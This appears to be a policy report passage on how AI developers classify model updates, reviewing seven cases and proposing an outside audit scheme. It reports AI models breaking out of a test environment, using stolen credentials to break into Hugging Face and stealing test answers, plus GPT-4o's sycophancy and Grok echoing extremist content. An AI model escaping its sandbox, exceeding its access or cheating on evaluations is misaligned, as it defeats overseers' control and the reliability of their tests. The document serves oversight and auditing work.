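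Two drafts in Congress would override state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A draft that Senate negotiators are considering would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The power to block a model would be stronger than anything in California's law, but how much it affected updates would depend on whether companies had to tell the government about them.

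For now, all three laws leave developers to classify their own updates, with different checks afterwards.

| Law | Arrangement | Who writes the test | What a regulator can do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | Self-classification, with reports to the regulator | The Code's drafters, with details left to the developer | Demand information, evaluate or restrict the model, and impose fines |
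| California's SB 53 | Self-classification, with public reports | The developer | Sue for up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Self-classification, with public reports and state filings | Probably the developer, unless the new office makes a rule | Make rules and enforce the law |

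## How developers' classifications have held up

No regulator appears to have ruled publicly on whether an AI developer put an update in the right class. Most public information about these classifications comes from the companies' own accounts, journalists and watchdog groups. Seven episodes since February 2025 have enough public detail to examine.

### Grok's instructions, February to July 2025

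xAI's chatbot Grok reads a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before each conversation. Editing the prompt changes how Grok behaves without any further training, and takes minutes.

In February 2025 an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's prompt to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had done this "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Users spotted the instruction because xAI let them read the prompt, and the company removed the instruction.

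On 14 May an employee changed the prompt again, and Grok began bringing up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had skipped the normal code review, according to BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*. The company promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked this to a new instruction, which xAI then removed, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that the company apologised, blamed "deprecated code" for making Grok echo extremist posts, and said the underlying model was not at fault. That may be true, but users get the model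 and its instructions together.

xAI doesn't seem to have given any of these changes a risk class or published tests of them. In the first two cases, by its own account, an employee bypassed whatever review existed. Publishing the prompts did at least let outsiders see later edits. When xAI adjusted Grok 4's prompt that month to fix two more problems, Willison (2025) could point readers to the record on GitHub.

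### Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Google's head of product for Gemini said the model had no card because it was experimental, according to a timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. By the time of that explanation, Google had offered the model to all its free users.

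Google told Fortune in early April that it had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming". It published a six-page card three weeks after the release and said a fuller technical report would follow with the final version. One AI governance expert called the card "meager". Fortune reported that Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". In August 2025 a group of British lawmakers accused the company of a "failure to honour" a promise it had made at an international AI summit. Google had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute only after releasing it.

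The label "experimental" was a warning to customers that the product might be unreliable. It was a poor guide to risk, because an experimental model that anyone can use exposes the public to the same dangers as a finished one. If Google did run the tests before release, though, its mistake was publishing late, not skipping the assessment. Earlier that year, OpenAI had also published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch.

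### GPT-4.1, April 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025. It told the news site TechCrunch that it would not publish a system card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". When the company added the model to ChatGPT in May, it posted results from its standard safety tests. It also argued that GPT-4.1 was no more intelligent than o3, which already had a system card.

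This answer depends on which model GPT-4.1 is compared with. It was much better at programming than GPT-4o, which many customers would have been using before, but it was no advance on OpenAI's best model. OpenAI's framework, which the company revised the day after GPT-4.1's release, covers every frontier model the company plans to release, but OpenAI decides which models count as frontier. The missing card caused no known harm, but until May outsiders had to take the company's word that the model didn't need one.

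### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

OpenAI expected the update to be "fairly subtle", so the company didn't announce it. Staff had tested several changes separately, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and each had looked beneficial. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. Because changes can interact in this way, a device maker that makes several at once has to assess them both separately and together.

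OpenAI ran its usual automated evaluations and safety checks, and tried the update on a small group of users. The results were good, but none of the evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the favourable user data and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The problem was obvious by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch and to explain the known limitations of even incremental updates.

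OpenAI seems to have kept at least part of that promise. When it released GPT-5.1 later in 2025, it published an addendum to an existing system card, with new tests covering emotional reliance and users who may be experiencing delusions.

### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, replaced one that OpenAI had placed below the High threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI treated the new model as High because it could not rule out that level of capability. The model completed 80 percent of a set of simulated network attacks, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor. There was a dispute about which safeguards the High classification required, but nobody seriously disputed the classification itself.

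The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required protections against the model misbehaving, such as by sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore also broken California's SB 53, which has required large developers to follow their own frameworks since January 2026. OpenAI replied that these protections were necessary only if a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

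The system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI acknowledges that the framework's wording is "ambiguous" and could give the impression that High cyber capability is enough. It says its internal monitoring at the time would not have been adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment, so its compliance depended heavily on its reading of the rule. OpenAI had seen no evidence that the model had the necessary autonomy, but it had no robust test for autonomy and relied on substitutes. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. This doesn't prove that the model could have evaded its developers for that long, but it makes confident claims that the model lacked autonomy harder to accept.

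OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute by amending the framework before the release. Instead, it used the document announcing the model to explain what it had meant by the framework. A device maker that finds the FDA's wording unclear can ask the FDA, whereas OpenAI both wrote the rule and decided what it meant when it wanted to release the model.

California's attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It does not appear to have announced any finding on the complaint since.

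### GPT-5.6 Sol and the Hugging Face break-in, July 2026

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and classified it as High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. In tests, the model could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on well-defended targets, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

Later that month OpenAI disclosed that Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken out of a test environment. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Several experts told Nolan that this looked like Critical capability. OpenAI didn't answer her questions about the threshold, and in August it still described Sol as High.

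Of the seven, this is the one most likely to have been misclassified, but that isn't proved. Two models took part, and the unreleased one may have done the hardest work. They got into Hugging Face partly with stolen credentials, according to KQED. One of the two tests for Critical requires attacks "of all severity levels" on many hardened systems, and Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, conceded that the flaws the models used might not qualify.

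OpenAI has since said that its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. This is relevant to how dangerous Sol was for customers to use, but not to how the model should be classified, because the thresholds concern what a model can do without those safeguards.

California's attorney general opened a formal investigation in August, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued the company in November. The attorney general's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A court could therefore examine OpenAI's testing without deciding whether Sol was in the right class. The break-in fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report relayed in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California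 to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI was more cautious with its next model. When it announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the unreleased Astra, it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security controls and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. It also said that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model.

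OpenAI had separately paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It kept its largest training run paused for longer, restarting it on 28 August. On 1 September, Astra became the first model OpenAI had classified as Critical. OpenAI released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra, initially limiting the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers.

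Because OpenAI had acted early, the final classification came after most of the decisions it was supposed to govern. But OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards, and it restarted the large run four days before it declared Astra Critical. OpenAI says its new security requirements were in place before the restart, but outsiders could not check whether they were good enough.

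The release led to another complaint, in which the Midas Project argued that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for Astra (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The allegation concerns publication and doesn't suggest that Astra belonged in a different class.

### Sorting the cases

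| Case | How the developer treated it | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's prompts | No known risk class | Outside the framework's scope |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Experimental release | Late publication |
| GPT-4.1 | Not a frontier model | Unclear rule |
| GPT-4o update | Subtle update | Outside the framework's scope |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | High, without the disputed safeguards | Unclear rule |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | Possibly wrong class |
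| GPT-6 Astra | Possibly Critical, then Critical | None in the class; missing publication alleged |

The GPT-4o update is the hardest to judge as correctly or wrongly classified. OpenAI admits that it misjudged how much the update would change the model, but its safety framework had no rule about sycophancy that it could have misapplied. Measuring the model's hacking or biology skills more accurately would have made no difference to this update.

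None of the seven is a proven misclassification, but that is weak evidence that developers classify well, because a developer that decides what "frontier" or "Critical" means is much harder to prove wrong. FDA staff, by contrast, could tell Olympus that its duodenoscope needed a 510(k) because the FDA had written the test and could apply it to the device.

### How much was commercial pressure?

Written evidence shows that commercial considerations entered some decisions. The clearest example is OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o launch, in which the company let favourable user data outweigh its testers' doubts. However, popularity with users isn't the same as revenue, and nothing in the account suggests that a manager ordered the launch to meet a deadline. In April 2025 Fortune reported that OpenAI had changed its framework so that it would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival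 had already released a similar one. The company doesn't appear to have used this provision in any of the seven cases.

Testimony from staff is scarcer. In August 2026 several state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident, quoting staff on the pace of evaluations and on monitoring that was disconnected (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). These quotations are second-hand evidence about how carefully OpenAI tested its models, and they don't show that anyone chose a lower class to save time.

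The remaining evidence that competition influenced developers is indirect. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card while advertising its lead over competitors. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex while trying to regain its lead in AI programming. The reported break-up of OpenAI's preparedness team, which the company disputes, came shortly before the Astra decision, but The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* notes that the sequence doesn't prove a connection. Companies in a race would probably behave this way, but so would merely disorganised ones.

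Astra is evidence that developers don't always give in to commercial pressure. OpenAI said its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered. Anthropic, its main rival, didn't join the pause. It said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But OpenAI made these decisions within weeks of an embarrassing break-in, while regulators were watching. It might be less willing to accept delays over a model that worried only its own staff.

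### The missing denominator

Nobody outside the companies can calculate how often developers misclassify updates, because there is no public list of all updates. Seven troubled cases would be far more alarming among 20 updates than among 2,000. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o alone in the year to May 2025, often combining many minor adjustments in a single update. By comparison, the NRC's inspector general could give a figure for the number of screening decisions at US nuclear plants.

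There are partial records of developers' changes. xAI's published prompts cover one kind of change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a dated log of updates, such as the September addition of appendices on two related models and on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. But the log can't reveal any changes that OpenAI didn't document. A model's name may not identify its version either. In 2025 Google redirected the dated name of one Gemini 2.5 Pro preview to a newer version, and customers complained that the date had become meaningless.

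The known cases are also a biased sample. Users noticed that Grok was praising Hitler and that GPT-4o was flattering them, and watchdog groups noticed when a prominent model was released without its documentation. If an update made a model slightly better at helping with a cyberattack but changed nothing ordinary users would see, the update could stay misclassified for months without anyone complaining.

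## Designing an outside check on the classification of model updates

Nobody outside an AI developer has a full list of its updates, so an external reviewer has to establish what the company changed before judging whether it classified each change correctly. Outside organisations already review parts of some developers' safety work, but they rarely review decisions to classify an update as minor.

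### Outside reviews that already exist

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would need to judge the risk. If Anthropic wrongly decides that a model falls short of the threshold, it therefore does not have to bring in a reviewer who might have caught the mistake. This problem is partly offset because the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review regardless, and at least 200 employees see the unredacted report and can object.

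About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could find that a Risk Report came out late. The review isn't meant to cover matters of substance, such as whether staff were right that an update was not "significantly more capable".

METR has reviewed more than the policy requires. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of its models automating research was very low, but found the evidence in the February Risk Report inadequate to show it. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one when summarizing a staff survey. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and Anthropic could have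 vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much greater access, came closest to auditing a classification. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private report was less certain, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. No estimate of this kind is precise enough to distinguish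 1.97 from 2. The review's main contribution was to show that the public version understated how close the judgement was.

METR has also checked at least one incremental update, Claude Mythos 5.1, before release. It had access to the model for ten business days, received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed an Anthropic employee (METR, 2026). METR worked unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit its summary.

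Governments test models too, under voluntary agreements. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. But the company still decides which models count as major and new, so an update it wrongly considers minor may never reach the government's testers.

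### Findings that expire

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for going further. It proposes that outside auditors examine whole companies, including models used only internally, and state how much confidence each audit deserves on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

The paper recommends level 1, which it considers the best of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mostly concern a particular system. At level 2, the paper's near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and assess the company more broadly. Auditors at level 4 could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

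For updates, the levels matter most when an auditor reads the company's list of changes. An auditor at level 1 would largely have to accept the list as complete, while one at level 2 could compare it with other records. An auditor would need level 4 to be confident that the company had not deliberately hidden an update.

Brundage and colleagues want reviews after major events, such as a release or a serious incident, in addition to periodic audits and automated monitoring. Each finding would list the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically if an important one stopped being true. Suppose an auditor finds a programming model safe to offer on the assumption that it can't run code on a remote computer. The finding would lapse on the day the company connected the model to a tool that lets it do so, even if the company's staff classified the change as minor.

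This works well for assumptions that someone can check without judgement, such as which tools a model has. Checking an assumption that the model's hacking skills "have not materially increased" takes judgement, which would bring back the original problem. Auditors also can't list assumptions they haven't thought of.

### What counts as an update, and what goes in the log

An outside check on classifications could combine these ideas with older ones from aviation, medical devices and nuclear power. For example, a developer might make 100 updates in a year and call 90 of them minor.

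Whoever designs an outside check must first decide whether "update" means only new training or anything that alters what people can do with the model. The FDA uses the broad definition for device software, and includes even patches. The broad definition also suits AI better, because a few lines in a system prompt were enough to change how Grok behaved. The definition should cover changes to training, standing instructions, tools, safeguards, the computation allowed for each answer, and who has access.

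The comparison with medical devices fails on frequency, because a pump maker might change its software a few times a year, while an AI developer might adjust a filter several times a day. The developer could classify routine adjustments that stay within stated limits once, as a group. For example, adding newly discovered attack phrases could be routine, but removing any phrase would need its own entry.

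The developer then needs a log, which should record for each update:

- what changed, when, and for which users
- the version last fully assessed, which serves as the baseline
- the class, the reasons for it and the name of the person who chose it
- what staff expected the update to do, written before they tested it
- any earlier classification that someone overruled.

Staff could fill in the log by hand, as device makers do with letters to file, or the release software could create an entry automatically and block any update without one. The automatic version is safer because companies don't always know what is in their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet during tests. The search found three break-ins but missed a set of transcripts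 that contained a fourth. Staff discovered the omission only while assembling material for METR. Preparing a complete set of records for an outsider can therefore reveal errors before the outsider has read anything.

A log of deliberate changes will miss accidental ones. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). So the log should also record regular tests of whether each safeguard is running and blocking what it should.

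### Triggers and doubtful cases

Next, the developer and the auditor agree on what will trigger a full assessment. They could set fixed triggers or rely on judgement. Medical device makers can agree on some changes with the FDA in advance, but those agreements depend on knowing which properties a change might affect. With an AI model, further training on programming problems could improve skills that nobody thought to list.

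Fixed triggers for AI should therefore mostly be events that are easy to recognise. A new kind of tool, a weaker safeguard, access for a new group of users, or six months since the last full assessment could each trigger another, whatever effect staff expect. A high score on an automated test could also trigger one.

The time limit also catches updates that everyone misjudged. In a June progress report, METR (2026) made a related argument, calling periodic assessment of companies "much more promising" for misalignment risk than assessing a single model when it goes on sale. METR had piloted periodic assessment earlier this year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026).

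The developer shouldn't be able to alter the triggers after seeing a test result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria and found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. It points out that without a record of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has sensibly revised a commitment or backed away from it. The developer should therefore record changes to the triggers in the same log as changes to the models.

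It will still be unclear whether some updates are significant. A company committee could decide, as at OpenAI, or an outside body could, as notified bodies do under EU device law. An outside reviewer is better here, with a short deadline and a rule that the update counts as significant until the reviewer answers. Meanwhile, the company could release the update to a small group of users.

An outside reviewer may not know how to classify an update either. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities with those tasks alone. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify. She wants outside investigators to concentrate on producing and publishing evidence.

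Cotra's objection is strong when reviewers must judge whether an update is dangerous, but much weaker when they check whether the company logged the update, met its deadline or added a tool, because those checks do not require a mature science of AI risk. When it is doubtful whether an update is dangerous, reviewers could publish the reasons for their decision so that later reviewers can draw on them.

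### Which minor updates to audit

Under-classified updates will be among the updates that the company called minor, so the auditor should sample them, just as NRC inspectors sample the changes that nuclear plants screen out.

Suppose that 3 of the developer's 90 minor updates should have been in a higher class. If the auditor reads 10 files at random, the chance that they include at least one of the three is

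1 − (80 × 79 × 78) ÷ (90 × 89 × 88) ≈ 0.30.

An automated screen can do better, for example by running a set of tests on each updated model and its baseline and flagging unusual differences. If it has an 80 percent chance of flagging each of the three wrongly classified updates and a 10 percent chance of flagging each of the other 87, the auditor can expect to read 2.4 + 8.7, or about 11 files. If the screen's misses are independent, the chance that it misses all three is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, so the auditor has about a 99 percent chance of receiving at least one, with almost the same amount of reading.

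Independence is an optimistic assumption, because the three updates might all improve a skill that the screen doesn't test, just as none of OpenAI's evaluations measured sycophancy before the GPT-4o launch. In the worst case consistent with an 80 percent detection rate, the screen either flags all three updates or misses all three, so the auditor's chance of seeing any falls to 80 percent. In a milder case, there is a 10 percent chance that a blind spot hides all three, and the screen otherwise flags each one independently with a probability of 8/9. The overall detection rate is still 80 percent, but the auditor's chance of seeing at least one is about 90 percent.

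| How the auditor chooses files | Files read | Chance of including a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 30 percent |
| Screen, with independent misses | About 11 | 99 percent |
| Screen, with a 10 percent chance of a shared blind spot | About 11 | 90 percent |
| Screen that flags all three or none | About 11 | 80 percent |
| The same screen, plus 10 unflagged files at random | About 21 | 87 percent |

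The random files in the last row add only seven percentage points, but they are the auditor's only way to find dangerous updates that the screen misses. Without them, an auditor whose screen found nothing could not tell whether the company had made no mistakes or the screen had missed every dangerous update.

If the auditor recognises only half of the wrong decisions they read, the chance of noticing at least one falls from 99 to 78 percent with the independent screen, and from 30 to 16 percent with 10 random files.

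Nobody knows the detection rate of such a screen. An auditor could estimate it by running the screen on updates that experts already agree were significant, but there are few of these. If the screen flagged 16 out of 20, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent. New kinds of update could also be harder to detect than the old ones.

Unlike a nuclear plant operator, an AI developer can keep a copy of every version of a model, so an auditor who gets a better test next year can run it on this year's updates.

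### Finding updates that are missing from the log

The log may omit some updates. Notified bodies make unannounced visits to look for undeclared changes to medical devices. An outsider can check for undeclared changes to an AI model by sending it the same questions over time and comparing its answers.

A single different answer proves nothing, because language models pick each word partly at random and an unchanged model can answer the same question in several ways. The tester therefore has to compare two sets of answers. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin used a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy. If k is a score for how similar two answers are, x and x′ are answers from the old version, and y and y′ are answers from the current one, then

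MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

If the model hasn't changed, answers from different dates should be about as similar as answers from the same date, so the gap between the two similarities should be close to zero. To find out whether a larger gap could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the dates on the answers many times and see how often the shuffled sets produce a gap at least as large.

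A test using a simple measure of text similarity had a median power of 77.4 percent with an average of ten answers per question, meaning it typically detected an altered model about three times in four. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the versions Meta had published.

A cheaper method can be used with services that reveal the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, though not all do. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes repeatedly requesting a single token (a word or part of one) and comparing the average probabilities. This method could detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

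These tests can show that a model changed but not whether the change matters, because a single harmless training step and a large gain in hacking ability could both trigger them. Even a dramatic change in answers can be misleading. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 98 to 2 percent in three months. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that every number tested was prime. The earlier version nearly always said a number was prime and the later one nearly always said it wasn't, so the model's behaviour had changed but its ability to recognise primes probably hadn't.

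Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A tester who checks an unchanged model every day and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on each test should expect about 18 a year. Lowering that chance to 0.1 percent reduces the number to roughly one every three years, but the tester will miss more small changes.

When an alarm goes off, the auditor should compare it with the log. If the company recorded an update that day, the auditor can move on. If not, the auditor should ask what happened. The company might have moved the model to different hardware or released something without recording it.

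Outside tests also miss a lot. A company could recognise the tester's questions and send them to an old version, or give an update only to certain customers. Outsiders can't test a model that the company uses only internally. For those models, the auditor needs access to the servers to compare digital fingerprints of the files in use with those in the log. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. The auditor would need separate records for tools and instructions stored elsewhere.

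### Who picks and pays the auditor

Notified bodies depend on the companies they assess, because those companies are their clients. AI auditing could avoid this problem by copying Gujarat's experiment with pollution auditors. Developers would pay into a central fund, and an independent body would assign the auditors at random.

Random assignment requires a reasonable number of qualified auditors, which AI doesn't have yet. If only three or four organisations could do the work, each would soon depend on good relations with every large developer. In the meantime, a body that doesn't answer to the company's managers could choose the auditor for a fixed term, so managers couldn't replace an auditor who criticised them. Anthropic already needs its trust's approval for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. Brundage and colleagues would add standard contracts, public disclosure of financial ties,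 and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers.

An auditor that works without pay, as METR did on Mythos 5.1, doesn't depend on the company for fees. It still depends on the company for access, which the company can withdraw more quietly than it can fire a paid auditor. The right to publish therefore matters as much as the money. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions. The company can still require the team to redact some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

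### Protecting the people who classify

An engineer who calls an update significant may delay a launch that hundreds of colleagues are waiting for. US law protects unit members at aircraft makers from undue pressure, and they have a formal role that the regulator knows about. An AI developer, however, may leave the classification to whoever is managing the release. The developer should therefore designate the people who classify its updates, tell the auditor who they are and keep their pay independent of launch dates.

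Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and doesn't let non-disparagement agreements stop them from raising safety concerns. But these reports go to people inside the company or on its board. Staff who classify updates should also be able to contact the auditor directly, without asking a manager first. This matters more at companies with weak internal checks. Seven of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero for internal audit, although a company may do more in practice than it promises in its framework.

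### What happens after a mistake

If the auditor finds that an update was wrongly classified, the company should first withdraw it or restrict who can use it while staff do the missing assessment. AI developers can often do this much faster than medical device makers. OpenAI, for example, withdrew an update to GPT-4o by restoring the previous version. But a company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and withdrawing an update won't undo an attack that it made possible.

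If the auditor finds the same error in several similar updates, the developer could lose the right to classify that kind of update and would have to send each one to the auditor before release. The FAA similarly took over issuing Boeing's airworthiness certificates, but without criteria for giving the authority back. A developer and its auditor should write down the criteria for restoring the developer's authority before the auditor takes it away.

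As long as nobody agrees on what "significant" means, fines should mostly be for concealment. A company that reports its own error should also face a lighter consequence than one that waits for the auditor to find it, or staff will have a reason not to look for errors.

A private auditor can't impose any of this alone. Either the company would have to agree to it in a contract it couldn't cancel at will, or a law would have to require it.

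### Objections

Developers have a legitimate interest in keeping training details secret, because they could help competitors. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Readers got METR's conclusions but could check little of the reasoning. Someone auditing classifications could reveal more with less risk, because the number of updates, the number audited and the number in the wrong class would be of little use to a competitor. The auditor could also disclose whether redactions affected its conclusions, as METR did. But Cotra's point that outsiders can't judge an evaluator without seeing its evidence still applies to individual cases.

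Making every update wait for an outsider would cause serious delays. Under this design, only doubtful updates and those that hit a trigger wait, and the auditor reads the files on minor updates after release. The wait could still be a problem, because one as long as METR's ten business days with Mythos 5.1 would take up two of the seven weeks between Anthropic's system cards for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. An urgent security fix should be able to go out immediately and be reviewed afterwards.

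The shortage of auditors is a better argument against full assessments than against reading files. At three days each, reading the 21 files in the last row of the table would take less than a third of one person's year. Testing a model thoroughly takes far more people, and the six METR employees at Anthropic have other things to assess. AI could help with the reading. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts in a wider search for break-ins. But the developer's own model might have the same blind spots as the model being checked, so the auditor should use a different model or keep reading some randomly chosen files personally.

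The charge of capture is harder to answer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and holds no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre with some of them. Its published disagreements with Anthropic are evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. But Gyges is right about authority, because an evaluator that can criticise a company only while the company gives it access is a weaker check than a regulator, however honest its staff are. Having a second auditor redo some of the first one's reviews would help to expose leniency, but only legal powers would fix the lack of authority.

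The system is most likely to fail through box-ticking. Staff could fill the log with stock phrases, and auditors could spend their time on missing signatures, as FAA teams often did at ODA companies. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own tests instead of only confirming the company's. Mixing test files with an agreed class in with the real ones would also expose careless auditors, especially if their supervisor published their scores.
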